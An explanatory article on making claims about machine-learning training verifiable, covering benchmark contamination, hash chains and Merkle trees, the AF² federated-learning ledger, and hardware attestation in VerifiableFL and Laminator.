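# Verifiable claims and tamper-evident records of how a machine learning model was built

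## What it takes to show how a model was built

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes training data. Whoever runs this process (the trainer) usually makes statements afterwards about the data used, the training procedure and the amount of computation. Buyers, regulators and other researchers act on these statements mostly on trust. Research in cryptography, computer security and AI governance aims to tie each statement to records that an outside party (the verifier) can check and that nobody can alter unnoticed.

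Trainers often claim that a model was not trained on the test set. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a high score on it means little if the questions and their answers were in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students whose identical exam scores of 92% don't show that one reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key. Outsiders cannot inspect a model's training data, and Angulo and colleagues argue that if the weights are secret, no amount of outside probing can verify that the training data and test set did not overlap. Their disclosure form accepts "unknown" as an answer because it is often the truthful one for such models.

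When a developer keeps its training data secret, auditors can use statistical tests to try to infer what the data included, since models tend to be more confident about text they have trained on. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such tests across 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. In a trial on one family of open models, whose training data is public, the best test was right 28 times out of 32, while another flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it, and so was right half the time. The best test works only if the auditor has reference texts that the model certainly never saw and that otherwise resemble the suspect ones, and it raises false alarms when the two sets differ in kind. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace open records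 of where the data came from.

The claim that a model never saw the test set also needs to be more precise before anyone can check it. Angulo and colleagues list five routes by which an answer can reach a model: the question itself, possibly reworded or translated; the document from which someone wrote the question; later news of the outcome the question asks about; many similar questions built on the same template; and a lookup during the test. Keeping the test set private closes only the first route, so a trainer can make a claim that is literally true and still misleading. A record of training does not cover answers that a model looks up during the test.

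### Training as a chain of updates

Training begins from initial weights, usually random numbers, written θ₀. At step t the computer takes a batch of examples dₜ, measures with a loss function L how wrong the model's outputs are on them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, one gradient step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; dₜ)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Most trainers use an optimizer that also remembers earlier gradients. That memory is the optimizer state, sₜ. With momentum, a common variant in which μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, the step becomes

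sₜ₊₁ = μ sₜ + ∇L(θₜ; dₜ),  θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sₜ₊₁

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) represents the general training step as a function f that takes the weights θₜ, optimizer state sₜ and batch dₜ and returns new weights and a new optimizer state: f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ) = (θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁). The settings, such as the learning rate and the model's architecture, are part of f. Anyone who has the weights, optimizer state, batch and settings can recompute the update, give or take small rounding differences between machines. If the run alters its examples at random, the state of that random process is also needed. The output of each step is the input of the next, so the whole run is a chain from the initial weights θ₀ to the released model.

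This notation makes vague claims precise. A claim about data concerns the batches dₜ, a claim about the recipe concerns f, and a claim about computation concerns the number of steps and the amount of computation in each. "The model never saw the test set" means that, for every t, the batch dₜ contains no test question, and that the starting weights θ₀ don't depend on the test questions either. The condition on θ₀ is easy to forget, but without it a trainer could start from weights already trained on the test set and still log a run whose batches contain no test questions.

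### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They use "verify" more loosely than mathematicians do, because the certainty it gives varies with the claim and seldom amounts to proof. Their examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor can test the first once the protocols are written down, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking the second. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

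Some claims about how a model was built can be set out as an assurance case, a structure borrowed from safety engineering. The nuclear, aviation and defence industries use assurance cases to reason about whether a system is safe. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence, such as test results, design documents or logs, supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Large claims are broken into subclaims, and a claim made without justification counts as an assumption.

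The test-set claim, put in this form, needs at least five subclaims:

- the starting weights were fresh;
- the log lists every batch in the run;
- those batches are the ones the computer actually processed;
- the released weights are the ones with which the run ended;
- a search of the batches for test questions, reworded versions included, found none.

Only the search can be done just by reading files. The items above it on the list are harder because they concern how the files relate to what happened in the data centre.

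In 2020 Brundage and colleagues complained that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design and development, pointed to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft, and asked standards bodies to write requirements. Progress has been modest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, still find the building of the most capable systems "largely opaque to external stakeholders". They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

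### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

The cryptographic tools for such records are old and cheap, and each guarantees something narrow.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. With the common SHA-256 algorithm, it is 32 bytes long, whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and no known method can find two different files with the same hash. A verifier who recorded a file's hash last year can therefore tell whether the file presented today is the same one.

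A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Nobody without the key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A valid signature shows only that someone used the key. *How to design a verifiable system*, from transparency.dev, gives the example of a phone that installs any update signed by the manufacturer. A thief with the manufacturer's key can send a malicious update to one victim, and nobody else will ever see it.

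A commitment fixes a value in advance without revealing it. It has to be hiding, so that others learn nothing about the value, and binding, so that its maker cannot later open it to a different value. A simple way to make one is to hash the file together with a long random number, which prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. A trainer can publish a commitment to its list of training data before the run and open it to a regulator a year later.

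A hash chain records entries in order. Each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ), where ‖ means joining end to end, so changing an entry changes its hash and every later one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger built this way. Each entry holds the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's scores on validation data and a commitment to the updated weights. The final fingerprint combines commitments to the dataset and to the initial and final weights with the number of entries and the last hash in the chain. The ledger binds the trainer only once someone else holds that last hash, because until then the trainer can rewrite any entry, recompute the hashes that depend on it and present a consistent chain.

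Checking one entry of a chain against its last hash means working through all the entries that follow. A Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on up to a single root, avoids this. Suppose a trainer saves eight checkpoints, copies of the weights at eight points in the run, with hashes h0 to h7:

```
                 root
              /        \
           P              Q
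         /   \          /   \
        A     B        C     D
       / \   / \      / \   / \
      h0 h1 h2 h3    h4 h5 h6 h7
```

The trainer publishes only the root. To show later that checkpoint 5 was among the eight, it gives the verifier the checkpoint file and the hashes h4, D and P. The verifier hashes the file to get h5, then computes C from h4 and h5, Q from C and D, and the root from P and Q. If the result matches the published root, the checkpoint belongs to the set, and the verifier has not needed to see the other seven. The full definition in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds one prefix to leaves and another to inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

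Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a trainer can use twenty hashes, 640 bytes in all, to prove that a given step belongs to a record of a million steps.

These short proofs of twenty hashes show presence, so they cannot establish the test-set claim, which is about absence. To check that claim, the verifier has to go through every batch, or the trainer has to use another structure that supports proofs of non-inclusion. Liu and Sharma therefore use separate queries for whether a sample went into training and whether it stayed out.

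An append-only log is a Merkle tree that keeps growing, usually run by someone other than the party making the entries. Suppose the trainer published the root P after four checkpoints and a new root after eight. The trainer can prove that the first four are unchanged by supplying only Q, the hash covering the last four, and the verifier checks that P and Q hash to the new root. For a log of n entries, such a consistency proof never exceeds ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. Laurie and colleagues specified logs of this kind for the certificates that browsers use to authenticate websites. The logs give a website's owner a way to notice a bad certificate, but don't stop an authority from issuing one. A dishonest log operator can still show different versions of the log to different clients, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital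 Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the approach to signed statements about software and other goods. It requires that everyone with access to a log see the same entries in the same order, and that auditors be able to repeat the operator's checks on each entry.

### Altered, false or incomplete

A verifier with a training log must find out whether anyone altered it afterwards, whether it was true when made, and whether it is complete. Hashing can only show whether the log was altered. For example, a trainer who used test questions at step 600,000 of a million could leave them out of the log before hashing it, and the hash would still match.

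It could edit the entry after publishing the root. The hashes would no longer match, and any verifier who looked would catch it.

During training, a developer could instead log a harmless batch that it didn't train on. Every hash would then match, the signature would be valid, and the operator of an append-only log would accept the entry. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the operator may be unable to read the entry because its contents can be encrypted. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that the checks on its ledger establish that the recorded evidence is intact and traceable, but not that anyone carried out the training correctly. Similarly, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that software can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining there.

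The trainer could also make an extra update after step 600,000 without logging it. The next entry would then commit to weights that include the hidden update. Every hash would still match, because a hash covers only what the trainer recorded. But a verifier who restores the weights recorded at step 600,000 and reruns the next logged step on its recorded batch will get different weights from those the log commits to. Leaving out an update in the middle of the chain therefore makes the next entry false, which a rerun can expose. A rerun can't expose what the trainer left out before the log began, such as training on test questions that already influenced the initial weights θ₀, or nine earlier runs discarded before reporting the tenth. Further training after the last entry is easier to catch, provided the verifier compares the released weights with the final commitment.

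To test whether a record was true when made, a verifier needs evidence beyond the record itself. This can be a rerun of some steps, a signed statement from hardware about the code it ran (attestation), or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on hidden data was correct and reveals nothing more. Balan and colleagues reviewed the cryptographic methods for each stage from raw data to deployed model and, as of 2025, knew of no system that linked all the stages so that the whole process could be verified.

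### Reproducing a result and verifying its history

Scientists who doubt a result usually repeat the work. In machine learning, that can mean getting the same result from the same starting conditions (Brundage and colleagues note that some people call this repeatability) or finding that a reported gain carries over to other settings. Neither shows what happened in the original run. Suppose a released model scores 92% on a test. If a second team follows the published recipe and also scores 92%, it has shown that the recipe can reach that score, but the released model may still have been trained on the test answers. If the second team scores 85%, the original trainer may have cheated or been lucky.

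Comparing the final weights does not help either. As Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck*, two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end in different, equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to compare against. But a few training steps can be reproduced, up to rounding error, from a recorded starting state and sequence of batches. *SciCheck* has the trainer publish one Merkle root for each pass through the data, covering that pass's checkpoints, before the segments that the verifier will rerun are drawn at random. Otherwise, a trainer who knew the draw in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest.

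The procedure was tested on small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, alongside a screen that looks only at gradient statistics. No statistical detector tested rated invented runs that copied genuine statistics as more anomalous than honest runs, but rerunning segments caught them. The rerun took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The whole procedure still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mostly because the screen requires the verifier to train a reference model. Passing verifies a run's history only from the moment the trainer posted its plan, so the ledger doesn't show what the trainer tried before then or what data those attempts used.

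## Signed claims in federated learning: the AF² framework

Federated learning lets several organizations train one model without pooling their data. Each participant, called a party, trains on its own records and sends the resulting weights to a coordinator, called the aggregator, which merges them into a shared model. Hospitals, banks and public authorities that are not allowed to share their records can still build a model together.

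The work goes in rounds. In round t, the aggregator sends each party a query, which for a neural network contains the current model Mₜ. Party i runs a local training procedure L on its dataset Dᵢ, often for many gradient steps, and returns its new weights Rᵢ. The aggregator then applies a fusion procedure F to the replies of the n parties:

Mₜ₊₁ = F(R₁, …, Rₙ)

A common choice of F is an average weighted by dataset size. If five parties have 700 examples each, each party's weights count for a fifth of the new model.

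A single organization training a model can in principle log every batch and every update. No member of a federation can do this alone, because the aggregator doesn't see the data behind the updates it receives, and each party sees its own data but not the other parties' updates. The training log is therefore split among organizations that may distrust one another.

*Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), from IBM Research and the Munich research institute fortiss, proposed the AF² framework (Accountable Federated Learning FactSheet). Participants sign statements about their own part of the work and collect them on a shared ledger. The framework is meant to combine verifiable claims and tamper-evident facts into arguments that an auditor can reproduce.

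The name refers to AI FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed in 2019. A FactSheet describes how the provider of an AI service built, tested and deployed it. It covers performance, safety, security and lineage, meaning where the data and models came from. Providers fill in FactSheets voluntarily, and readers mostly have to trust that the contents are accurate. AF² instead generates the FactSheet from signed ledger entries.

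### Four requirements

Baracaldo and colleagues call a federated system accountable if its claims are:

- verifiable, so that for each step there is evidence that the participants carried it out as specified and that the specification was sound;
- undeniable, so that every party has explicitly agreed to the specification and nobody can later disown what they did;
- auditable, so that any third party can prove misbehaviour, which requires being able to reproduce the process;
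- tamper-evident, so that the record covers every interaction and an attempt to corrupt it will very probably come to light.

The framework's signatures and ledger can provide undeniability and tamper evidence, within the limits of any signed log. Verifiability is harder, because signed entries can show that everyone loaded the same specification but not that the specification was good. Auditability depends on how much of the process an outsider can repeat, which is severely limited in federated learning because the data is private.

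### Who signs what

A project owner writes the specification and chooses the predicates, which are statements about the run that software can evaluate as true or false from the ledger entries. The owner could be a consulting firm, the lead member of a consortium or a group representing all the parties. An auditor, from inside or outside the federation, reads the results.

Before training, the participants generate signing keys, and the service that runs the ledger receives their public keys. They then make the following entries, each signed with the maker's secret key.

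| Stage | Signer | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Admin service, for the project owner | The specification: procedures for pre-processing, local training and fusion, the hash function, the numbers of parties and rounds, and the settings |
| Set-up | Aggregator | The specification it loaded |
| Set-up | Each party | The specification it loaded |
| Pre-processing | Each party | The hash of its raw data and a statement of where the data came from |
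| Pre-processing | Each party | The hash of the processed data and the routine that produced it |
| Each round | Aggregator | The query it sends to each party |
| Each round | Each party | The query it received |
| Each round | Each party | Its training procedure, settings, data hash and new update |
| Each round | Aggregator | The current model, the parties that replied and the updates it merged, or a note that too few replied |
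| Post-processing | Aggregator | Any procedure applied to the finished model, and the result |

With n parties and K rounds, this comes to K(3n + 1) + 3n + 3 entries. The example that Baracaldo and colleagues describe has five parties and ten rounds, which gives 178 entries.

Pre-processing has its own entries because mistakes there are easy to make and hard to see from outside. In a medical federation, one hospital's table might list patients' age in the first column while another's lists weight. Both hospitals would train without an error message, but the merged model would be wrong and possibly dangerous. If both have signed statements describing the pre-processing routine they applied, an auditor can spot the difference without opening either table.

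A party signs its update before sending it, so it is committed to that update before the aggregator replies. The aggregator signs its list of updates only after merging them. Its entry identifies the model from the start of the round but not the new one. An auditor can take the new model from the next round's queries and check whether merging the listed updates produces it.

### Comparing two accounts of one event

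Some predicates compare an entry with the specification, for example to check that every party used the prescribed learning rate. Others count over many rounds, for example to check that the aggregator included all parties equally often. But an entry that matches the specification may have been copied from it rather than recorded from what the party did. The ledger is better evidence when two participants with different interests have each signed an account of the same event.

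Consider the claim that the aggregator used the updates the parties sent. Suppose that in round 5, party 3 signs an entry that gives the hash of its update as 7c1e (shortened here) and sends the update off. The aggregator then signs a list in which party 3's update has the hash 90ab. In Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, a simplified check could look like this:

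```
mismatch(T, P) :- sent(P, T, H1), merged(T, P, H2), H1 != H2.
missing(T, P)  :- sent(P, T, H), not received(T, P).
```

The rule `mismatch` applies to party P in round T if the hash that P signed differs from the one the aggregator signed for P. The rule `missing` applies if P signed an update that the aggregator never acknowledged. Checking either rule doesn't require the training data or the weights.

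The first rule catches the misreport in round 5 but doesn't show who is responsible. The aggregator may have swapped the update, or party 3 may have logged one update and sent another. An auditor could tell which happened from a copy of the message signed by party 3, but the published algorithm has participants sign their ledger entries and doesn't mention signing messages. In the prototype, a cloud service relays all messages and passes evidence to the ledger. This gives the auditor a third account of what was sent, provided the auditor trusts whoever runs the service.

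An aggregator can also avoid a mismatch between the two entries by copying 7c1e into its list but merging a different set of weights. To catch this, the auditor has to fetch the updates, rerun the fusion procedure and compare the result with the model in the next round's queries. Averaging five sets of weights takes little computation, and the prototype keeps the exchanged models in an encrypted store for such reviews. The auditor also needs the aggregator's held-out data if the fusion procedure uses any.

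An auditor can check the aggregator's work quite thoroughly without seeing any party's data. But if the aggregator and a party collude, they can sign matching false entries about what they sent each other. An auditor who reruns the merge can then check only whether the invented update is the one in the model.

### The prototype and the citizens' texts

The use case comes from German local government, where cities invite residents to submit written ideas and complaints, which staff then sort by subject. fortiss' *Center for AI* describes the goal as a classifier that helps cities respond faster. The texts can contain private details, and Baracaldo and colleagues write that the cities had no legal basis for sharing them. June 2022 slides in *Trustworthy AI in the EU ecosystem* (2024), a presentation by the EU-funded innovation hub network DIH4AI, show Munich, Augsburg and Nuremberg as the parties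 and fortiss as the aggregator. In at least one version of the prototype, the researchers simulated three cities by randomly splitting one city's texts.

The team built the ledger on Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software for a closed group of known organizations. Like any hash chain, the ledger protects against rewriting only if independent organizations hold copies. In *Accountability in a Permissioned Blockchain*, Kuesters, Rausch and Simon (2020) set out to prove that if a Fabric ledger's consistency fails, others can identify the participants at fault.

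The rules run in Evidentia, software from fortiss that combines the ledger with Datalog. In *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*, Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014) had already used Datalog to express the arguments of assurance cases, with rules that could call outside tools. A rule like that could rerun the merge instead of only comparing what people signed.

Baracaldo and colleagues give sample entries from a run with five parties and ten rounds. Party 0 attests to 703 training texts and supplies their hash, and the aggregator attests to a test set of 391 texts. The settings include a learning rate of 0.1, one pass through the local data per round, and a rule to stop training once accuracy reaches 90%. The aggregator reports an accuracy of 43.7% in round 2 and signs the hash of the model it sent out in round 3.

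The fusion procedure in this run is Krum, which protects against bad updates by choosing the update closest to its neighbours and discarding the rest. One log entry records that the aggregator selected update 4 in round 5. With Krum, an update's absence from the new model is not a sign of cheating, so the rules have to distinguish the updates the aggregator received from those it selected. An auditor can use the log to count how often each party's update was selected. A city whose residents write about unusual problems could fail to be selected in all ten rounds. Its texts would then have had no influence on the model, even though everyone had followed the specification and signed truthful entries.

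One of the printed entries is wrong. The evidence column gives the component that loads the data as "CivitasKerasDataHandler", but the corresponding log entry names the Krum fusion component. This is probably an error in the paper rather than the system. A rule that compared the entry with the specification would catch it, but a signature check would not, because an incorrect entry can still have a valid signature.

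At the end, the software generates a FactSheet that lists the predicates in a table, with a green check beside each claim Evidentia has verified. The auditor can open the evidence behind these claims. The FactSheet also shows how the model's accuracy changed over time. It is closer to a checklist than to an assurance case, since it doesn't explain how the checks support a larger claim, such as that the model treats all residents fairly. Baracaldo and colleagues leave claims derived from laws and contracts to future work.

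They also conclude that the framework makes non-compliance easy to detect, which is more than their evidence supports. They report no trial in which a participant broke the rules, so they have no detection rate or false-alarm count. They do not measure how much time, storage or network traffic the logging adds. The prototype shows that a team can collect the entries and evaluate the rules on them.

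### A party that describes its own data falsely

Cross-checking cannot verify what a party says about its own data, because no other party has seen that data. Suppose a city removes every complaint about its housing office from its texts before training. It hashes the reduced file, signs the hash, and states that the file contains all submissions from its participation website. It then trains on exactly this file and sends the true result.

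Every check passes even though the statement about the data's origin is false. The data hash stays the same from round to round, the update the city signed is the one the aggregator received, and rerunning the merge gives the right model. No other participant has signed anything that contradicts the statement.

A party can also use this gap to gain influence over the model. If the average is weighted by dataset size, a city with 703 texts could include each text twice and declare 1,406. If the other four parties have 703 each, the city's weight in the average rises from a fifth to a third. Checking the declared size against the file and the file against the hash would not reveal the duplication, because both would match.

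If an auditor gets permission to inspect the data on the city's premises, the hash forces the city to produce the same file, and the auditor can repeat the local training on it. This would expose a city that had hashed one dataset and trained on another. The auditor would see the duplicated texts by simply inspecting the file, but would find the missing complaints only by comparing it with another source, such as the website's database or copies kept by residents. Such an inspection also gives up some of the privacy for which the cities chose federated learning.

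Signed descriptions of data have the same weakness outside federated learning. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built around a bill of materials, a list of a product's components used in manufacturing and software development. For a model, it lists the datasets and, optionally, the people who contributed. The publisher issues the list as a verifiable credential, a signed digital document whose origin and integrity anyone can check. A dataset can have its own credential. In one example, a university signs the dataset's hash together with a statement that the data was ethically sourced.

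The AI Scrutineer, a web page, shows users the model's components, with a green tick if the signature is valid. Barclay and colleagues say the tick means that the publisher made the statements and nobody has altered them since. Users must judge whether the statements are accurate by how far they trust the publisher. The researchers tried the system on a sample model trained on census data, with partly simulated entries, and left an evaluation with real users for later.

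Unlike a log of past events, their design lets an issuer revoke a credential. If researchers discover years later that a dataset is badly biased, its publisher can withdraw the credential for the data, and anyone who then looks up a model that lists the dataset will see a warning. The warning appears even if the model's publisher does nothing or no longer exists, but it depends on the dataset's publisher being willing to admit the problem.

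### Costs, and the conflict with privacy

A newer system, *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), gives some idea of the overhead of such logging. A task coordinator merges the updates, while a blockchain records hashes of the updates and models, along with deposits and rewards. Clients lose their deposit if they reserve a place in a round and then deliver nothing usable. Earlier systems also combined hashes with financial incentives. For example, BlockFLA penalized clients caught planting hidden behaviour in the model.

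Balla and Lalis trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with up to 200 clients over 12 rounds. The largest run took 5,026 transactions, which matches their formula of 2 + R(2N + 2) + N for R rounds and N clients. An AF² federation of that size would make 7,815 signed entries. The stored models and updates took up 144.9 MiB and the hashes on the chain 0.163 MiB, so keeping the weights off the chain saves nearly all the space they would need there. Accuracy was identical with and without the ledger, as expected when both runs merge the same updates. The chain ran locally, so the experiment doesn't include the delays of a public network.

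An auditor of such a run fetches each update, checks its hash and format, reruns the merge and compares the result with the published model. If the validation data is public, the auditor can also recompute the clients' rewards. Balla and Lalis rate this as weaker than a cryptographic proof of the merge but stronger than trusting a coordinator who publishes nothing. In their failure tests, every round finished even with up to half of the updates missing or unusable, but this gives little evidence of how often the system would detect a dishonest participant. A client can still submit a well-formed update designed to damage the model, and the coordinator can still selectively leave out updates, though the omission is visible on the chain.

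Privacy causes a more basic problem. To rerun a merge, an auditor needs the individual updates, which can leak information about the training data. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) notes that attackers can in some settings reconstruct training examples from an update. Many federations therefore use secure aggregation, in which the aggregator learns only the combined result. It then cannot sign a list of the individual updates it merged, so the simple comparison of hashes no longer works.

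VeilFL records much less. Each client splits its update x into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two aggregators. Together, the aggregators can check that x is not too large (‖x‖² ≤ B for an announced bound B) without either learning x. Clients take part anonymously. The public log records only faults, which occur when a client submits twice in a round or both aggregators reject an update. One committee can link repeated faults to the same unknown client, and after an agreed number of linked faults, a second committee can help reveal who the client is.

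The overhead is small. Creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and verifying it 3.01, not counting the size check, and the public part is 608 bytes long. But outsiders can no longer repeat the size check. When the aggregators reject an update, the log can verify their two signatures but not their verdict. Mishra and colleagues assume that both aggregators follow the protocol and don't collude. They also leave harmful updates within the size limit out of scope, so a city that left out its housing complaints would pass here too.

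### What came of it

The 2022 slides also mention PIANAI, a platform then being developed to make joint AI projects accountable. In its *FLA* project (January to July 2023), the fortiss group extended the work towards legal compliance by combining ledger records with a library of formalized claims about the EU's AI Act and data protection law. The test case was again a classifier for texts from users of German public services. Sellami, Bueno Momčilović and colleagues (2023) described design patterns for such federated systems and built a prototype to evaluate them.

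*FederatedTrust* (2023), a method for scoring the trustworthiness of federated models, includes the completeness of the FactSheet in its assessment of accountability. A complete FactSheet can still be false, and *FederatedTrust* lists monitoring of participants as a separate item.

As a further step, Baracaldo and colleagues suggested using trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a processor that can attest to the code they run, to provide evidence of what the parties and the aggregator did. *ExclaveFL* (2024) uses such hardware to record each transformation that affects the model. Google has also moved the training for its Android keyboard off users' phones. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how phones now upload encrypted examples that only approved programs in trusted execution environments can decrypt. A public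 log lists those programs.

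## Hardware that signs what it ran: VerifiableFL and Laminator

When members of a federation sign statements about their own work, they can sign false ones. Trusted execution environments move the signing into the processor. They isolate a program from the machine's operating system and administrators, and the chip signs a statement identifying the code it loaded. A trainer who wants to misreport then has to get past the chip's protections.

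Older designs such as Intel's SGX isolate a single program in an enclave. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others), so ordinary training software runs inside without being rewritten.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a trainer really ran program C on dataset D and got model M.

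1. The chip loads C into the isolated environment and hashes it. This hash, H(C), is the measurement.
2. The regulator sends a random number that nobody has used before (a nonce), so that the trainer can't reuse an old answer.
3. C reads D and hashes it, trains the model, and hashes the result M.
4. C passes the nonce and both hashes to the chip, which signs them together with the measurement: σ = Sign_k(H(C), nonce, H(D), H(M)). The trainer has no access to the secret key k, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate for the matching public key.
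5. The regulator checks σ, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer's own key, checks the nonce, and compares H(C) with the hash of an approved program.

A valid signature on an unknown program means little, because the program could train on one file and report the hash of another. So somebody has to read C and vouch for it, but the regulator doesn't need to see D. Even if D is secret, H(D) is a fixed label that links this attestation to others about the same file.

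### Why VerifiableFL attests every transformation

Many systems attest a machine once, before training starts. In NVIDIA's federated learning software NVFlare, for example, each participant first collects evidence about its hardware, driver and firmware for validation (NVFlare, *Confidential Computing*). In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too little to support claims about the finished model. Their system, first called ExclaveFL and last revised in 2026, builds on NVFlare but attests each step separately.

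A start-up attestation shows the state from which training began, so it remains valid even if a hospital swaps its dataset between rounds six and seven. Systems that rely on it also depend on secrets inside the trusted execution environment, such as the key to an encrypted connection. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make these environments leak their contents, and anyone who obtains the connection key can send a fake update that seems to come from the attested machine.

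Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, an environment that protects only integrity. Nobody outside can change its code or data, but the researchers assume that an attacker may be able to read all of it. Only the key that signs attestations stays secret. It sits in a separate security processor where software can't reach it, so an attacker who spies on an exclave may learn the data but can't forge a record.

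On AMD's chips, this needs a small firmware change that only AMD can make. The prototype replaces the security processor with a virtual Trusted Platform Module (a software version of a common security chip). This module runs inside the virtual machine it reports on, so the experiments measure the design's speed but not its resistance to leaks.

### From single records to a graph

Each time an exclave transforms data, it produces a signed record with three parts: hashes of the named inputs, the measurement of the code, and hashes of the outputs. One round with two data providers looks like this:

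```
dataset 1 -> train -> add noise --+
                                  +--> merge -> update model -> next round
dataset 2 -> train -> add noise --+
```

The noise hides the influence of individual people's data on the update. To audit a run, software discards every record whose signature fails and links two records wherever an output hash of one equals an input hash of the other, producing a graph that leads from the final model back to the datasets. In AF², matching hashes show that two participants agree. Here each hash also comes with evidence of the code that computed it, so an aggregator would have to run code that the auditor hasn't approved to list one set of updates and merge another.

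| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| A participant changes the code of a task | A measurement that is not on the list of approved programs |
| Someone alters an update on its way | An input that matches no output, so a link is missing |
| A provider skips the noise, or the aggregator leaves a provider out | Valid records, but a graph of the wrong shape |
| A provider changes its dataset between rounds | Different dataset hashes in different rounds |
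| A provider trains on data that it never cleaned | A dataset hash that no cleaning task produced |

The dataset hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the provider's data disk, combined with a random number. The exclave checks each block against the tree when reading it. An auditor can therefore check the last two rows of the table without seeing any data.

A record proves that at least one execution of the code turned these inputs into these outputs. Guo and colleagues point out that withholding records creates inconsistencies in the graph, but this is true only of records that later ones depend on. Unless the approved code fixes the random numbers, a provider could train five times in one round with different ones and submit the update it likes best. The graph would still look complete because nothing links to the other four attempts.

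Guo and colleagues measured VerifiableFL's overhead on Microsoft's Azure cloud with four providers, ten rounds and six models. Compared with ordinary virtual machines, VerifiableFL slowed training by 5% to just under 10% for five of the models. The largest was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. LeNet, a very small image classifier, trained 11% more slowly. Confidential virtual machines alone slowed training by 1% to 7%. Signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds and hashing a gigabyte of data takes 687 milliseconds. Much of the remaining overhead therefore comes from moving the model between exclaves, each of which has its own virtual machine. A cleaning task that removed abusive text took 257 seconds per provider and lengthened the GPT-2 run by 2%.

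Auditing also takes little storage and computing time. For 100 providers and 1,000 rounds, simulated records took up 162 MB, and an auditor's computer checked the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds. All of these experiments test speed. Guo and colleagues explain how an auditor would catch each deviation in the table but report no trial in which participants cheated.

### Laminator's property cards

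Developers often publish a datasheet about the training data and a model card, a short document on the model's intended use, training and test results. As with FactSheets, readers mostly have to take both on trust. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) groups such documents as property cards and backs their entries with attestations. A short Python script, the measurer, runs inside an SGX enclave, computes an entry and has the hardware sign it.

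For training, the enclave takes a dataset D, a file A that describes the model's architecture and a file T with the training settings. It computes the trained model M = Train(D, A, T) and signs the hashes of D, A, T and M. Other enclaves attest to the makeup of a dataset, such as the share of women in it, to a model's accuracy on a test set, or to a single answer from the model.

The hashes link these attestations. Suppose one attestation records that a third of the people in dataset 3fa2 are women, another that model b81d was trained on 3fa2, and a third that b81d scores 81% on test set 5c07. A buyer with all three knows that the model that scored 81% was trained on a dataset in which a third of the people are women, without having seen the data or the model.

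Duddu and colleagues write that Laminator can attest any property that a programmer can express in Python. A measurer could therefore search dataset 3fa2 for the questions in test set 5c07 and attest that it found none. This would give a verifier evidence that the questions are absent, which the short Merkle proofs can't provide, and the training data could remain secret. The attestation would also cover the starting weights, since the enclave builds the model from the architecture file. However, the search might miss reworded questions.

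A verifier of such a card needs two roots of trust, meaning keys that it accepts without further checks. The chip maker, here Intel, holds one and certifies the keys that sign attestations. Outside certifiers hold the other and vouch for things that can't be computed from the data, such as where a dataset came from or whether it suits a particular use. Duddu and colleagues name the Canadian research institute CIFAR as an example of such a certifier. Somebody must also approve each measurer, because the enclave will sign whatever the script computes. Even an approved script can have bugs, so an attestation that a trainer used a privacy-protecting algorithm doesn't show that the programmers implemented it correctly.

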